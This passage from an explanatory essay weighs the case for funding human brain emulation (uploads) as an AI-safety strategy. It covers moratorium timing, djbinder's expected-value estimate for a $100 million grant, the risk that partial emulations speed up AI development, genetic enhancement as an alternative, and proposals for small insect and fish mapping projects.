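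Whether this would help uploads depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how capable AI is when it starts. Waiting two or three months before each new generation of models would give developers more time for safety tests, but nobody could build an upload in that time. If a complete pause started now, today's AI could help with uploading, but djbinder's schedule relies on much stronger AI. The project might therefore take closer to the 20 years or more that Schons expects, and the pause would have to last as long.

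Uploading would benefit most from a long slowdown that began once AI could do most of the research but before it could escape human control. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Lifland and others published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ten years would be enough for an AI-assisted project that took two and a half to four years, even if it failed once, but not if Schons's dates are right. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

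A slowdown could also free computer chips for uploads. Djbinder uses a projection that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of those could run 50 uploads if each needed 20,000 chips, or about 15 if each needed the 68,000 chips required to hold a brain's uncompressed data. If developers stopped training larger models, uploads might get a larger share than that.

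Uploads could also matter after the immediate danger from AI has passed. If people wanted a century of careful thought before deciding what to do with the distant future, it would make little difference whether uploads took three years to build or thirty, so this use gives no reason to hurry. Djbinder deliberately leaves it out of the memo, though it may be the best reason to want uploads eventually.

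### What $100 million might achieve

Djbinder also estimates the benefit of spending $100 million on brain emulation before advanced AI arrives. The estimate counts only the scenario in which a global moratorium on AI is in force and the earlier spending lets an uploading project finish just before the moratorium collapses instead of just after.

Suppose the moratorium collapses at a constant rate *h* per month, the uploads would take *T* months to build, and the spending saves *Δ* months. The chance that the moratorium collapses during the months saved is roughly

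*hΔe*^(−*hT*).

This is highest when *h* = 1/*T*. A much more stable moratorium would probably last long enough anyway, and a much less stable one would collapse too soon for the time saved to help. With *T* = 12 and *Δ* = 0.3, the highest value is 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%. Djbinder reduces the figure to 0.3% because the real rate of collapse probably isn't the one that makes speed most valuable.

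The estimate then multiplies this 0.3% by three other guesses:

- a 10% chance that uploads would be useful for safety at all
- a 10% chance that a moratorium is politically possible, if they are useful
- a cut of ten percentage points in the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, if uploads arrive in time.

The result is 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or three in a million. For a $100 million grant, that is 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. Smaller grants achieve more per dollar. Djbinder expects $10 million to save half as much time as $100 million, which gives 1.5 basis points per billion, and thinks a grant of that size might be worth making. A $1 billion grant would achieve only 0.05 basis points.

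The estimate multiplies its inputs, so an error in any of them changes the answer in the same proportion, and nobody has good evidence for the last three. The time saved is only 0.3 months because djbinder thinks advanced AI would make most earlier work obsolete, especially on the update rules. If early research saved three months instead, and uploads had a 30% chance of being useful, the answer would be about 30 times higher.

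Events since djbinder wrote the memo affect the estimate in both directions. Prominent calls for a slowdown may make a moratorium more likely. But Lifland and colleagues now expect advanced AI in about a year. djbinder expects almost no benefit from the spending if advanced AI is less than five years away, because such a small field can't hire people and build laboratories that quickly.

### How partial success could speed up dangerous AI

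That calculation leaves out any harm the research might do. The essay from the opening section that calls brain emulation research net harmful starts from how neuroscience advances. Researchers learn about the brain piece by piece, and some cells, chemicals and timescales are much easier to study than others. Partial emulations, such as a model of a single neuron that stays accurate for days, would therefore exist long before anyone could emulate a whole person.

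If a partial emulation revealed a better way to learn, an AI company could use it immediately, because the company wouldn't need to reproduce anyone's kindness. Uploaders would still need to emulate the rest of the brain. The research would therefore do harm until it was almost finished, and most projects that difficult are never finished. The essay reports that one company, Flourish, already has $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm.

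The essay considers several ways to avoid this danger and finds a problem with each.

- A project could work in secret. But it would need many people for many years, and some of them would leave and take what they knew elsewhere.
- It could copy the brain without trying to understand it. In practice it would have to understand some parts to succeed, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex and train it.
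- It could leave out the update rules. The result would be a frozen emulation, perhaps no more useful than a language model.
- It could use machine learning to fill the gaps. The result might seem human for half a minute, then become gradually stranger as it learned in ways that no human brain does.

Djbinder replies that neuroscience contributes very little to AI. Brain research inspired the original idea of an artificial neural network and an early design for recognising images. It contributed nothing significant to backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, or to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Djbinder guesses that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant research. Multiplying these gives 0.21% of a year, so spending $100 million would bring advanced AI forward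 by about 0.8 days. The estimate ranges from 0.2 to 4 days, depending on how pessimistic the inputs are.

The essay accepts that AI may have borrowed little from the brain so far, but says this is because emulation has made so little progress. A project that came close to uploading someone would offer far more to borrow. Looking only at the average speedup can obscure this kind of risk. For example, a 1% chance of a discovery that brought dangerous AI forward by a year gives an average speedup of 3.65 days, near the top of djbinder's range.

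Djbinder calls a day's acceleration negligible, but the estimated benefit is also tiny. If losing a year of preparation for advanced AI raised the risk of catastrophe by just 0.14 percentage points, losing 0.8 days would raise it by about three in a million, which would cancel the entire benefit of the $100 million. Most people worried enough about AI to want uploads would say that losing a year is much worse than that. The research therefore looks slightly harmful on the memo's own averages. This depends heavily on the 3% figure, though, and djbinder thinks the most likely value is zero.

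The case that the research is dangerous is weaker if AI advances quickly. If AI overtakes human researchers in 2027 without help from neuroscience, partial emulations made in the 2030s can't bring that date forward. But a long pause in AI development would make the research more dangerous again, because developers who couldn't train larger models would have a strong reason to seek better algorithms, and the brain is an obvious place to look. Uploads would be most useful during a long pause, so any agreement that made time for them would also need to restrict AI based on the brain.

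The essay allows some exceptions. Wiring maps may be safe if their makers don't try to work out how the brain learns. A crash programme to finish an upload might also be worthwhile if somebody else had already discovered the dangerous algorithms, since the programme would then reveal little that was new.

### Starting from a normal brain

Benson-Tilsen agrees that humanity needs more capable people to handle AI, but he would rather produce them through genetics. He calls emulation a "0-to-1 move" because engineers have to build a working mind from nothing, whereas the other methods modify a brain that already works.

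The method he favours is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell that has many genetic variants linked to higher intelligence. Existing genetic scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is about √0.12 ≈ 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. A genome that scored ten standard deviations above average should then raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. That is less than half the seven standard deviations he thinks are necessary, and the estimate holds only if the scores still work far outside the range of people who have ever lived.

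The main technical obstacle is the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. An embryo can't develop normally if these marks are wrong, and researchers don't fully know how to set them.

Genetic enhancement has two advantages over uploading. The child would have an ordinary body, brainstem and upbringing, so its values would come from the same sources as anyone else's. The research would also be of little use to AI developers, since a list of helpful gene variants doesn't explain how a brain thinks.

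But a genetically enhanced child can't consent, and has to grow up. Someone born in 2030 would turn 20 in 2050, after even Schons's date for a human emulation. Benson-Tilsen thought there were probably some decades left before AI became a catastrophe, but having that much time looks much less likely now. After a ten-year slowdown in AI, the enhanced people would be very clever but still children. If governments could hold AI back for thirty years, genetic enhancement would probably be the safer choice.

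Other methods would work on adults but have their own problems. Benson-Tilsen thinks that editing genes in an adult's brain could add two or three standard deviations at most, because much of the brain's development is already over. Getting the edits into enough cells is hard, and the editing can damage DNA. Implants that link distant parts of the brain might need more than a million connections to make a large difference. Current implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

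The hopeful commenter on *We have to Upgrade* doubts that these enhancements could keep people level with AI for more than a few weeks or months, since AI would keep improving while their brains stayed much the same. Enhanced people could still help by making better decisions early on. The commenter considers emulation a more promising project for early advanced AI, but warns that knowledge of the cortex might lead to dangerous AI first.

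### The case for modest funding now

According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), everyone in the world who works specifically on brain emulation could fit in one workshop room. A small amount of money could therefore make a noticeable difference, but a large amount would be hard to spend well.

Schons proposes a project of about $100 million to record and map the whole brains of many insects or young fish. It would show how much data a good model needs and which parts of the brain it can leave out. Nobody can sensibly plan a human upload without knowing both. A failure would also be a fairly cheap warning against spending tens of billions of dollars on a human upload.

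Mowshowitz's general advice on planning for AI supports this. He thinks a plan shouldn't depend on superintelligence arriving after 2027, but should include a fallback in case it does. Uploading can't be anyone's main plan for 2027, but it could be part of the fallback.

It is hard to find work that helps uploading more than it helps AI. Research on the update rules would do the most to make an upload possible, but those rules are also what AI developers would most like to copy. Mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem seems safer, since it would reveal more about motivation than about learning. Better tests of whether an emulated animal has kept its original preferences would also help uploading and be of little interest to anyone building ordinary AI.

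Schons first became interested in emulation because he hoped it would make AI safer. He is now less certain that it would, given how fast AI is moving, but he still wants the research for what it could reveal about mental illness and consciousness. Those benefits don't depend on emulation keeping ahead of AI, so they are probably a better reason than AI safety to fund his work on fish and flies.
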